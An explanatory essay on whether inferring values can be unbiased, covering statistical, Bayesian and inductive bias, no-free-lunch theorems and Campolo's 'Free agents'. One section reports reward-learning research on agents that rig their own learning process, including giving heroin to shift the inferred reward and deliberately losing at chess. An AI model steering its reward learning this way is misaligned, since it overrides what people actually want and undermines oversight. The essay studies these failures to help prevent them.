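# Can the inference of values be unbiased, or only less biased?

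## What it is to infer values, and what "unbiased" can mean

Value inference is working out what someone wants or cares about from what they do and say. People do it when they choose a present or wonder why a friend turned down an invitation. Economists do it when they estimate preferences from purchases, and researchers in artificial intelligence do it when they train a system on human choices so that it will act on what people want. Two observers can watch the same behaviour and reach different conclusions about the wants behind it, which raises the question of whether any method of inference can be unbiased, or only less biased than the others.

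A man says that he wants to eat well. On five days he has lunch in a canteen that offers cake and fruit for dessert, and on four of them he takes cake. He may want cake and have taken fruit once for a change, or he may want fruit but be weak-willed and have resisted the cake only once.

Suppose that on the first explanation he values cake above fruit and takes the thing he values more on 80% of days. On the second he values fruit above cake and takes the thing he values more on only 20% of days. Either way, the chance of cake on a given day is 0.8, and the chance of the exact run of desserts that the observer saw is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082. The five lunches therefore don't change the observer's odds between the two explanations, whether those odds started at even or at nine to one. Another five hundred lunches would give a very good estimate of the chance of cake, but they wouldn't change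 the odds either.

The man said that he wants to eat well, but people who want cake say this too. If people who want fruit say it with probability 0.9, and people who want cake with probability 0.5, then his remark moves even odds to nine to five, or about 64% for fruit. If both groups say it equally often, his remark is no evidence either way. These probabilities do not come from the lunches, so whoever infers the man's values has to assume how what people say relates to what they want.

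### The parts of an inference procedure

An inference procedure is a rule that takes observations and returns a hypothesis, or a weighting of hypotheses. We can describe the man using three terms. His reward function, R, gives each outcome or action a number for how much he values it, for example 1 for cake and 0 for fruit. His policy, π, is a full description of what he would do in each situation, which in the canteen is "cake with probability 0.8". His planner, p, is the way he turns values into behaviour, including any mistakes, so p(R) = π. The two explanations of the lunches have the same policy but different reward functions and planners. A complete hypothesis about him must therefore include both a planner and a reward function.

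A procedure for choosing among such pairs has six parts, and bias can get in at every one.

1. The observations. Someone decides what to record. The canteen's till has a line for every dessert that the man bought and none for the days on which he walked past the counter.
2. The set of hypotheses. A procedure cannot return an answer that is not in the set. If every reward function in it concerns food, then "he sits with his friends, and they sit by the cake" is not an available answer, however true it may be.
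3. The prior, meaning the weights that the hypotheses carry before the procedure uses any observations. In the canteen the lunches cancel out, so the prior simply is the result: put 0.9 on "wants cake" at the start and 0.9 comes out at the end.
4. The link from values to behaviour, that is, which planners the procedure allows. A common assumption is that people mostly choose what they value more. It sounds modest. In this case it removes the weak-willed explanation before the first lunch, and cake wins with certainty.
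5. The rule for choosing. A procedure can report the whole weighting or only the heaviest hypothesis. At 64 to 36 the second rule reports "fruit", and whoever reads the result never learns about the 36.
6. The rule for ties. If two hypotheses weigh the same and the procedure takes the first on its list, then the order of the list settles the matter every time, and "cake" comes before "fruit" in the alphabet. A coin would not have that defect.

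Bias can also move from one part to another without getting smaller. Excluding weak-willed planners at the fourth step has the same effect as including them with a prior weight of zero. So we learn little from the claim that a procedure has an even-handed prior until we know which hypotheses it includes and which planners it allows.

### Five things that "biased" can mean

In the broadest sense, a procedure is biased if it departs from some standard, so calling it biased is meaningless until the critic names the standard. A dietitian and a pastry cook, for example, would probably judge the canteen's inference by different standards.

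People who study learning and induction use the word more narrowly. For them, an inductive bias is whatever makes a procedure prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the observations equally well. This sense matters most for the lunches, because the example is designed so that both explanations fit equally well. Any procedure that settles on one of them either has an inductive bias or chooses at random.

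In statistics, bias has another meaning: an estimate is biased if it is off on average over repeated samples. The share of five lunches at which the man takes cake is a statistically unbiased estimate of how often he takes it, but it does not estimate what he wants. Another concern is that a learner might influence its own result. For example, a canteen manager who earns a bonus for giving people what they want could put the fruit out of reach, record that people kept taking cake, and collect the bonus.

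Sometimes a procedure is called biased because it favours some people's values over others'. If the canteen wants to know what "the staff" would like for dessert, someone has to decide how much this man's preferences count relative to his colleagues'. His doctor and the cake supplier may each interpret his lunches in a way that suits them, and a procedure that adopts either interpretation favours that party's values, even if it does everything else correctly.

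A procedure can be unbiased in one of these senses and biased in another. If the man wants fruit, the procedure "always answer fruit" is right every time, and so right on average, yet it is about as inductively biased as a procedure can be, since no observation could change its answer. A coin toss between the two explanations has no such preference, but it is wrong half the time if the man wants fruit. Which of the two is less biased depends on which sense is meant.

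A cognitive bias in the person observed is different from a bias in the procedure that infers his values. The man's weak will, if he has one, is a cognitive bias, a systematic mistake of his own, and in the notation above it is part of p. A fair procedure can still find that he is weak-willed. A procedure that never attributes mistakes to anyone is biased, because it counts every lapse as something the person wanted. An observer who attributes every choice he dislikes to weakness makes the opposite error. Both procedures are biased about how biased other people are, which is perhaps why the two uses of the word are so easy to confuse.

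### The exchange under *Free agents*

The question of whether bias can be eliminated altogether came up in a discussion under *Free agents* (2023), an online essay by the independent researcher Michele Campolo. A common plan for making an AI system act well is to write human values down, or have the system infer them from human data and behaviour, and then make sure it follows them. Campolo instead proposes building an agent that forms its own moral beliefs. Part of his reason is clear from a puzzle in which he asks readers to imagine that it is the year 1500 and to design a machine that can convincingly explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea, although many people around them think the opposite. A procedure that accurately inferred the values of people in 1500 would presumably have produced values that supported witch hunts.

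In the essay's toy model, an agent moves around a graph. Each vertex in a set V is a state of the world, each arrow is an action leading from one state to another, and an evaluation f: V → ℝ assigns a number to every state. The agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. Its designer chooses the first version of f. The agent later revises f by reasoning, a skill it learns by using it, much as it learns to get around the world.

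One commenter found three difficulties with this. The commenter's own essay, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, is about AI systems that learn to predict human preferences while acting on what they have understood so far. From that point of view, the toy model had no way to represent uncertainty. The commenter wanted a weighted collection of rival world models and rival evaluations, with roughly Bayesian reasoning over the whole collection, in other words a set of hypotheses and a prior.

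The second difficulty was that f scores states, not acts. The commenter argued that the designer who makes this choice has already sided with consequentialism, the view that outcomes settle what is right, against deontology, which judges the acts themselves. The third concerned culture and education, which *Free agents* describes as influences on the moral conclusions people reach. The commenter could not tell whether they were meant as evidence or error. Cultural differences can only add error if moral truth does not depend on culture, but they should be very informative if it does.

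Campolo writes in his reply to the second difficulty, "Building an agent that is completely free of any bias whatsoever is impossible," but gives no argument for this. He also doubts that this particular bias matters much, since an agent could in theory arrive at a world model and an evaluation that reflect the view that value depends on actions. That seems right, provided that the description of a state can include how the state came about. Two states that differ only in whether somebody lied along the way can then receive different numbers. The toy model can therefore still include act-based ethics among its hypotheses, although it makes them more cumbersome to write down. Whether that is a handicap depends on how a procedure treats cumbersome hypotheses.

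He was more tentative about the third difficulty. Some basic moral statements might hold whatever the culture, and others might not. He suggested running agents in different environments, with different starting biases, to see how far their conclusions overlap. The commenter answered that humanity has already run this experiment at length, that the Golden Rule turns up often while much else varies, and that humans in any case share an evolutionary psychology and a set of inductive biases. Another commenter added that agents who are in contact can agree merely because one culture has spread, citing the legend of the Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, in which seventy scholars work in isolation so that contact can't explain their agreement.

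Both objections seem sound as far as they concern bias. If many agents with different starting points independently reached the same conclusion, that would be good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on how their starting points differed. But it would be no evidence about a bias they all shared, and a designer can only vary the starting points in ways they have thought of.

*Free agents* itself aims for an agent that behaves ethically, not necessarily one without bias, and says that success will depend on a balance between built-in biases and learning from the environment. Campolo takes the same position in a later post, where he assumes that reasoning agents come to agree on what matters. He describes how such an agent might develop from a creature pushed about by conflicting impulses into one that acts on its own conclusions. He grants that any artificial agent will start with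 some biases that humans chose and pick up more from data that humans produced. He thinks this helps, because human biases make the agent more likely to conclude that reducing suffering is better than increasing it. It is reasonable to want such a bias, but an agent that has it is not neutral between those two conclusions.

### Simplest hypotheses, with ties at random

In the later post, Campolo models an agent that adds up how strongly its various impulses push towards each available action and takes the action with the largest total. He mentions ties between actions only in passing and leaves them aside to keep the model simple. He does not propose a least-biased method for inferring values, so the following proposal is not his and is best left unattributed.

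One way to infer values is to write out all the hypotheses, each a planner with a reward function, in some fixed language. The procedure discards those that do not fit the observations and keeps the shortest of the rest. If several are equally short, it picks one uniformly at random.

The proposal is attractive because none of its instructions mentions cake, fruit or anybody's interests. Someone who calls it the least biased method presumably means this in the inductive sense. Any procedure that returns a single answer about the lunches has to break the deadlock somehow, and this one uses only brevity, then chance if the candidates are equally short. The proposal doesn't guarantee being right on average, and it doesn't specify whose lunches to watch.

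Applying the method to the man in the canteen raises a small difficulty, because fit is a matter of degree. A hypothesis on which he takes cake with probability 0.7 gives the observed run a chance of about 0.072, against 0.082 for the two explanations above, so it also fits reasonably well. The method needs a threshold for fit, or some rate at which to trade fit against length. Suppose it has one, and only the two original explanations are left. "Values cake and usually takes what he values more" is about as long in English as "values fruit and usually takes what he values less". If they are equally long in the fixed language too, the method picks one by coin toss. Given the same five lunches, it will conclude half the time that the man wants cake and half the time that he wants fruit.

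## Two exact senses in which value inference can be unbiased

Two of the meanings of "unbiased" have mathematical definitions, so one can prove whether a procedure meets them. The first, from statistics, concerns estimates that are right on average. The second, from research on reward learning, concerns learners that can influence what they find, like the canteen manager with the bonus.

### Right on average

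The statistical bias of an estimate is

E[estimate] − true value,

where E is the average over all the samples that an observer might have drawn from the same person. An unbiased estimator makes this difference zero whatever the true value happens to be, a requirement that *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) calls uniform unbiasedness. The words "whatever the true value happens to be" matter. The rule "always report 0.8" is right on average about a man who takes cake 80% of the time, and wrong about everyone else.

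Take a person who chooses A over B with probability p, independently each time. To get from p to values we need a planner, and a common choice is one on which the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its value:

p = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)), which gives R(A) − R(B) = log(p/(1−p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is 0 when the person picks each option half the time, 1.386 at p = 0.8 and 2.944 at p = 0.95, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Assuming this planner excludes the weak-willed explanation of the lunches, and anything we can prove about bias here holds only under that assumption.

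Suppose that the observer watches n choices and counts X choices of A. The average of X is np, so the observed share X/n is an unbiased estimate of p. For the value difference there is no unbiased estimate at all. An estimator based on n choices is just a list of numbers t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, one to report for each possible count, and its average is

Σ tⱼ · C(n, j) · pʲ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j choices out of n. Whatever numbers are on the list, this sum is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. If n is 1, for example, it is a straight line from t₀ to t₁. A polynomial stays finite as p approaches 1 and the log-odds does not, so the two cannot agree at every p. Reporting a random number for some counts doesn't help either, because it only averages several such polynomials.

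The appendix to *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring how far a model's stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, also proves the converse and credits the result to Paul Halmos (1946). The quantities that have an unbiased estimator from n yes-or-no observations are exactly the polynomials in p of degree at most n. This excludes many quantities besides the log-odds, including the plain odds, p/(1−p), which are the example in *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016). The proof in *V-ECE* concerns |p − ½|, which in the canteen is the man's distance from indifference, whichever dessert he prefers. Its graph has a kink at ½, and no polynomial has a kink. An observer can therefore have an unbiased estimate of how often the man takes cake, but not of how far he is from indifference.

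Statisticians are used to asking whether an unbiased estimate exists. That is the first question about unbiased estimates in R. R. Bahadur's lectures, which *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) revisits.

### Less biased for whom?

The obvious estimate of the value difference is log(X/(n−X)), but it is infinite whenever all the choices go one way. At p = 0.8 a sample of ten choices is all A about 11% of the time. A standard repair adds a half to each count:

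log((X + ½)/(n − X + ½)).

With ten choices, the corrected estimate is 3.045 if all ten are A, 1.846 for nine, 1.224 for eight and 0.762 for seven. At p = 0.8, those counts have probabilities of about 0.107, 0.268, 0.302 and 0.201. The average estimate over all possible counts, weighted by probability, is 1.375, close to the true difference of 1.386. At p = 0.95, the person chooses A all ten times in about 60% of samples, which gives the maximum estimate of 3.045. The average estimate is then 2.504, below the true difference of 2.944.

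Adding a quarter instead of a half gives a different pattern:

| Chance of choosing A | True value difference | Average estimate, adding ½ | Average estimate, adding ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 1.375 | 1.521 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 2.062 | 2.372 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 2.504 | 2.960 |

The half correction is much less biased than the quarter for someone with a moderate preference, but much more biased for someone at 0.95. Which estimator is less biased overall depends on whose preferences we give most weight, or on how common each strength of preference is. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985), in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit*, studied the half and a rival correction by David Cox, and found neither "universally effective in reducing bias".

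The impossibility proof assumes that the number of choices has a limit. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) drops that assumption and gives an unbiased estimate, but the method can require many observations. The observer picks a number r of at least 2, watches until the person has chosen option A r times, and records how many choices that took, N₁. The observer then starts a fresh run and watches until the person has chosen option B r times, which takes N₂ choices. The estimate is H(N₂ − 1) − H(N₁ − 1), where H(m) is 1 + ½ + … + 1/m. For example, if r is 2, and the man takes his second cake at the third lunch of the first run and his second fruit at the ninth lunch of the second, the estimate is H(8) − H(2), or about 1.218.

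Mendo proves that this estimate averages exactly log(p/(1−p)) for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The two runs take r/(p(1−p)) choices on average. With r = 2, that is 12.5 lunches at p = 0.8, about 42 at p = 0.95 and about 202 at p = 0.99. For a man who never takes fruit, the second run never ends. Setting a limit would make an unbiased estimate impossible again, because any plan with a maximum number of trials has a polynomial average, as the proof in *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) shows. So only an observer who is prepared to wait indefinitely can have a statistically unbiased estimate of the value difference.

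### Why a Bayesian estimate is biased, and why that can be good

Many methods of value inference are Bayesian. They start with a prior, update it on the observations, and report the posterior mean, which is the mean of the resulting distribution. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any report under the observer's own prior. But it is biased, except in a trivial case. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) derives this as a corollary of a more general theorem, and a direct proof takes a few lines.

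Let θ be the quantity of interest and δ the estimate. Averaging over both the prior and the data, the expected squared error is

E[(δ − θ)²] = E[δ²] − 2E[δθ] + E[θ²].

1. If δ is the posterior mean, then for any given data the average of θ is δ, so E[δθ] = E[δ²].
2. If δ is unbiased, then for any given θ the average of δ is θ, so E[δθ] = E[θ²].
3. If δ is both, all three averages are equal, and the expected squared error is E[δ²] − 2E[δ²] + E[δ²] = 0.

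An estimate can therefore be both only if it is always exactly right, except in cases with probability zero. Any observer who is still uncertain after seeing the data has to give up one of the two. The proof requires finite averages and a proper prior, meaning one whose weights add up to 1.

For example, with a uniform prior on p, the posterior mean after X choices of A in ten is (X+1)/12. For a person with p = 0.8, this estimate averages 0.75 over many samples, which is 0.05 too low. For a person with p = 0.2, it averages 0.05 too high. These errors cancel when we also average over all the people in the prior, so the estimate is right on average in the Bayesian sense even though it is statistically biased for each of these two people.

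Such a bias can be worth accepting if it lowers the mean squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. At p = 0.8, the observed share has no bias and a variance of 0.0160. The posterior mean has a variance of 0.0111 and a squared bias of 0.0025, so its total error is smaller, at 0.0136. At p = 0.95, the posterior mean has the larger error, 0.0089 against 0.0048 for the share, so which estimator does better again depends on the person.

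When an observer estimates several people's values at once, that dependence partly disappears. Willard James and Charles Stein proved the classic result in 1961. Suppose the observer measures the value differences of k people, once each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. These raw measurements are unbiased. The observer then multiplies each one by 1 − (k−2)/S, where S is the sum of their squares. This usually pulls them all towards zero and makes them biased, but if k is at least 3, it lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. If ten people are all truly indifferent, the expected error falls from 10 to 2. If their true differences are very large, the reduction is close to zero but still positive.

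The guarantee covers only the group's total error. Suppose nine of the ten people are indifferent and the tenth has a true difference of 3. S is then typically about 19, and a measurement of 3 shrinks to about 1.7. The total error still falls on average, but the tenth person, whose preference is unusual, gets a worse estimate than the raw measurement. A canteen that wants to serve its staff as a whole may find that acceptable, but the tenth person may not, and statistics doesn't settle which of them is right.

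Some biases bring no such benefit. *On Improved Loss Estimation for Shrinkage Estimators* (2012) gives an example of estimating θ², which we can read as how much the person cares, ignoring direction. Suppose we have one measurement X of θ, again with a normal error of variance 1, and a seemingly neutral prior that is flat over the whole number line. This prior is improper, so the theorem above does not apply, and the posterior mean of the value difference θ is X, which is unbiased. With the same prior, the posterior mean of θ² is X² + 1, which averages θ² + 2 and is therefore too high by 2 on average. The unbiased estimate X² − 1 has a smaller expected squared error at every θ.

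Even there, an unbiased estimator is not quite what one wants, because X² − 1 is negative whenever X is between −1 and 1, and the square it estimates can't be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the estimator too high on average but never makes any estimate worse. *V-ECE* makes the same replacement for calibration errors, which can't be negative either. Its recommended estimator was negative on 83 of 528 simulated datasets, and setting those estimates to zero cut its normalised error from 34.5% to 29.8%.

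More data reduces the conflict. Noorbaloochi and Meeden show that if each observation alone gives an unbiased estimate of a quantity, the posterior mean and the average of those estimates approach each other as observations accumulate. So observers with different priors can expect to agree eventually. The result applies to p, the man's chance of taking cake, but not to the choice between the two explanations of his lunches.

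### Learners that can steer the result

In statistics the observer normally has no influence on the true value or on how the person behaves. A system that learns values while acting on them may have a lot of influence. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a definition of bias for this case in a post called *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. Let h be a history, the full record of what the learner did and saw, and let σ be the learner's own policy. A learning process assigns each reward function R a probability given the history. The expected probability of R under σ is then

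Σ P(h | σ) · P(R | h), summed over all histories h.

The process is unbiased if, for every R, this number does not depend on σ. The canteen manager's process is biased, because moving the fruit might raise the expected probability of "they want cake" from 0.5 to nearly 1.

Armstrong's main argument is that such a bias can make a learner choose an option that is worse under every reward function it is considering. A reader of the post gave a numerical example. An agent can give a person heroin, or ask first whether they want it. If it gives them heroin, it sees their look of ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it adopts one that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Both functions rate asking 2 higher. But an agent that maximises its score under whichever function it ends up adopting compares 5 for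 giving heroin with 1 for asking, so it gives the heroin.

The same reader wondered whether the learning process was at fault. If the agent chose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and updated the estimate only afterwards, it would have no reason to seek a convenient update, so it could be safe even if its learning were biased. Armstrong replied that the current estimate depends on the agent's past actions. Both points seem right. An agent that doesn't anticipate updates has no incentive to steer them, but its earlier actions can still shift the estimate by accident.

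An unbiased learner can also make choices that look bad at first. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, and a plan to find out which one is correct and then pursue it yields 1 on the correct function and −2 on the other. The plan's expected value is −½ on each function, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The plan is still the better choice, because the −2 is always on the function that turns out to be wrong.

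### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single definition with two. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the learner's history is only evidence about which environment it is in. A process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the history onwards, the learner's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities.

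The second definition differs slightly from the one in Armstrong's post. Suppose that "likes both equally" is exactly halfway between "wants cake" and "wants fruit". If a learner swapped certainty about the halfway function for even odds on the other two, the probabilities would change but the average would not. The post's definition counts this as bias, but the paper's does not. An agent that maximises expected reward gains nothing from the swap, because its expected reward depends only on the average.

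The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking pays 10 by the banker's function, and medicine pays 1 by the doctor's. The same rule for learning gets three different verdicts, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents certainly agree, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was there already.
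- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent offers even odds. But it is influenceable. Where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent settles the career.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child simply picks its reward function.

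Suppose there is a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function is correct. In the riggable case the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But that choice is worse by 1 under both reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, in which it follows one policy when another was certain to do better by every candidate reward function. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice, but its reward functions can always be relabelled so that it does.

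They also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions. The uninfluenceable process can require odd reward functions. In the case with four equally likely combinations, a child whose parents would both say "banker" ends up with 1.5 times the banker's function minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

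An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent is rewarded for a win by white or by black at chess, and the agent plays the matching side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse which color's win will be rewarded, but not which side it will play. The two rewards are equally likely whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

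To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers put the parents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a cost of 0.1 for each step. The father stood nearer than the mother. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. A counterfactual agent pursued whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, and the researchers stipulated that her answer was the correct one. Both learned by trial and error, and their best policies had these values:

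| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second it avoids both parents, because asking would commit it to the less lucrative career, and takes the money while still formally undecided. In the third it asks the father because he is closer. The researchers built these toy problems to bring out the faults, so the results are weak evidence of how often real systems would behave this way, but they do show that each fault can arise from ordinary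 reward maximisation.

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general method for constructing an uninfluenceable version of any learning process. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody *will* write in an envelope has an incentive to write it itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on. However, the designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct the learner later therefore has a reason to accept some bias in this sense.

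### Neither sense implies the other

Deciding when to stop watching is also a policy, and it shows how the two senses differ. Suppose that the man takes cake with probability 0.8, and that the observer stops after one lunch if he takes cake and after two if he doesn't. The observed share of cake is then 1 with probability 0.8, ½ with probability 0.16 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.88. If the observer always watches one lunch, the share averages 0.80. The share is statistically unbiased for a fixed number of lunches, but the observer can raise its average by choosing when to stop.

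The posterior mean from a uniform prior has the opposite properties. It is statistically biased, but under the observer's own prior its expected value is ½ with either stopping rule. This guarantee depends on the prior, so a manager who knows more than the observer can still steer the observer by choosing the rule. If he knows that the true chance is 0.8, he can expect a posterior mean of 0.600 after one lunch and 0.623 under the other rule.

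A process can also be impossible to steer and have nothing to do with what the man wants. The canteen could settle his values by tossing a fair coin that nobody can touch, with heads for cake and tails for fruit. Each reward function then has an expected probability of a half whatever the manager does, so the process meets Armstrong's original definition. It is also uninfluenceable, because the answer depends only on the coin, which is part of the environment. Yet the answer is wrong half the time. The rule "always answer cake" meets both definitions too. A method that always identified the man's wants correctly would also meet them, but by these definitions it would be no less biased than the coin.

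## Why a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise

A coin toss can pick the man's values without inductive bias, but it uses no evidence from his lunches. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without such bias, relying only on its observations, can repeat what it has seen but has no grounds for predicting anything else. In the definition that Gordon and DesJardins quote from him, bias is any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances".

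### Eight meals and 256 possible tastes

Suppose the canteen's main courses are hot or cold, spicy or mild, and with or without meat, which makes 2³ = 8 meals. The man either likes a meal or doesn't, and he reports this honestly and without mistakes. We therefore know the planner, and the only unknown is the reward function, which is the set of meals he likes. There are 2⁸ = 256 such sets. A learner with no inductive bias starts with all 256 as candidates and gives them equal weight.

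The man has tried five of the meals:

| Meal | Does he like it? |
|---|---|
| Hot, spicy, with meat | Yes |
| Hot, spicy, without meat | Yes |
| Hot, mild, with meat | Yes |
| Cold, spicy, with meat | No |
| Cold, mild, without meat | No |
| Hot, mild, without meat | Not tried |
| Cold, spicy, without meat | Not tried |
| Cold, mild, with meat | Not tried |

Each answer halves the number of sets that fit, so eight remain, one for every way of filling in the last three rows. Four of them include tomato soup, the hot, mild meal without meat, and four leave it out. Different answers would have produced the same tie, because for every fitting set that includes the soup, there is another that differs only in leaving it out. Both fit equally well, since the man hasn't tried the soup. Even after seven meals, the learner would have two sets left, one that includes the eighth meal and one that doesn't.

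Most people would guess that the man likes hot meals. That is one of the eight sets, but so is "hot meals that are spicy or contain meat", which excludes the soup. The five answers give no reason to prefer one set to the other.

An inductive bias breaks the tie. Suppose a second learner considers only sets defined by fixing some of the features, such as "mild" or "cold and spicy". There are 28 of these, counting "everything" and "nothing", and only "hot" fits all five meals. The learner therefore predicts that the man will like the soup and dislike the two untried cold meals. Three of the five meals would have been enough for this prediction: the hot spicy one without meat, the hot mild one with meat, and either of the cold ones. But if he then dislikes the soup, none of the 28 sets fits, and the learner has no answer.

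A milder bias avoids that. The learner can keep all 256 sets, with half of the prior weight divided equally among the 28 and the other half equally among the remaining 228. After the five meals, the probability that the man likes the soup is about 74%, and if he dislikes it, some sets still fit. So inductive bias comes in degrees, but a learner with none stays at 50% for every meal the man hasn't tried.

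No further lunch could break the deadlock over cake and fruit, but here one bowl of soup would eliminate four of the eight sets. Someone who can wait until the man has tried every meal doesn't need to generalise. That is feasible with eight meals, but twenty yes/no features give about a million, which is too many for him to try.

### Equal weights on what?

Giving every possibility the same weight does not allow a learner to be unbiased and still learn. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out what happens under two ways of assigning equal weight. Suppose the man has had ten chances to take cake and has taken it every time, and we want the probability that he takes it at the eleventh.

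One option is to give equal weight to every sequence of eleven choices. Only two of the 2,048 sequences begin with ten cakes, and one ends in cake and the other in fruit. They have the same weight, so the probability of cake after ten cakes is 1/2, as it was before the first lunch. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes Carnap, who rejected this weighting because it amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point back at least to George Boole, who noticed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, earlier draws are no guide to later ones.

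The alternative is to give equal weight to every possible *number* of cakes, from 0 to 11. Each of the twelve counts gets 1/12, shared equally among the sequences with that count. Only one sequence has eleven cakes, so it gets the whole 1/12. Eleven sequences have ten cakes and one fruit, so the one with the fruit at the end gets 1/132. The odds that the last choice is cake are therefore eleven to one, a probability of 11/12. A uniform prior on the man's chance of taking cake gives the same figure.

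Each weighting is equal in one respect and unequal in another. Giving every total number of cakes equal weight makes the all-cake sequence 462 times as probable as any particular sequence with five cakes. Giving every sequence equal weight makes a total of five cakes 462 times as probable as a total of eleven. Anyone who applies "equal weights" therefore has to choose what to weigh equally, and here switching from sequences to totals changes the answer from 1/2 to 11/12.

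There are many options in between. Carnap later arranged such rules on a scale, his continuum of inductive methods, which Psillos and Stergiou (2024) cover in *Probability and Induction*. After s cakes in n lunches, the probability of cake at the next is

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ can be anything from zero upwards and sets how slowly the learner gives up its initial even odds. After ten cakes in ten lunches, λ = 0 gives certainty, λ = 2 gives 11/12, λ = 10 gives 3/4, and as λ grows without limit the answer falls to 1/2. Carnap's objection to that last value is that it makes learning from experience impossible. It's a good reason to want some other λ. But it is a reason for having an inductive bias, and it doesn't make any particular λ neutral.

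### What Wolpert's theorem averages over

The best-known general result of this kind is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, the kind of learning in which the examples come with correct labels. David Wolpert proved it in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In its simplest form there is a finite set of inputs, such as the eight meals, and a true function f that gives each input one of two labels, such as "likes" and "dislikes". A learning algorithm A takes some labelled examples and returns a guess for every input. Its error is the share of wrong guesses on inputs *outside* the examples. Then, for every A,

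average error of A over all possible f = 1/2.

With k labels instead of two, the average is (k−1)/k, which is what blind guessing achieves.

The average counts every possible set of tastes equally, rather than by how common it is among people who eat in a real canteen. In the example, eight sets of tastes remain possible after five meals. Whatever three predictions a learner makes, all three are right for one set, one is wrong for three sets, two are wrong for three sets, and all three are wrong for one set. That makes 12 errors in 24 predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through almost the same case with bowls of oatmeal.

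Counting only unseen inputs matters, because otherwise an algorithm that memorised its examples would beat one that forgot them. How errors are weighted matters too. If the penalty is 3 for serving a meal the man dislikes and 1 for withholding one he likes, then the average penalty per new meal is ½ for "assume he dislikes everything new" and 1½ for "assume he likes everything new". The algorithms are no longer tied, although neither has learned anything from the five meals.

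Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Each is a fixed rule for getting from data to predictions, so the theorem covers both, and on average over all f they do equally well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert admits that it's difficult to construct a function on which anti-cross-validation does better. He also remarks that scientists argue about nearly every other inductive bias, but that nobody disputes the one that favours cross-validation.

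He uses the uniform average to prove a result about algorithms, without claiming that problems in the world are uniformly distributed. The result is that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to, and any advantage on some problems is offset by an equal disadvantage on the others. Someone who prefers one algorithm therefore needs an argument about which problems will come up.

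### The uniform average is a strong assumption

The most common reply is that averaging over all functions equally is itself a strong assumption. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) with the colour of the sky. If every possible sequence of sky colours is equally likely, then even after people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

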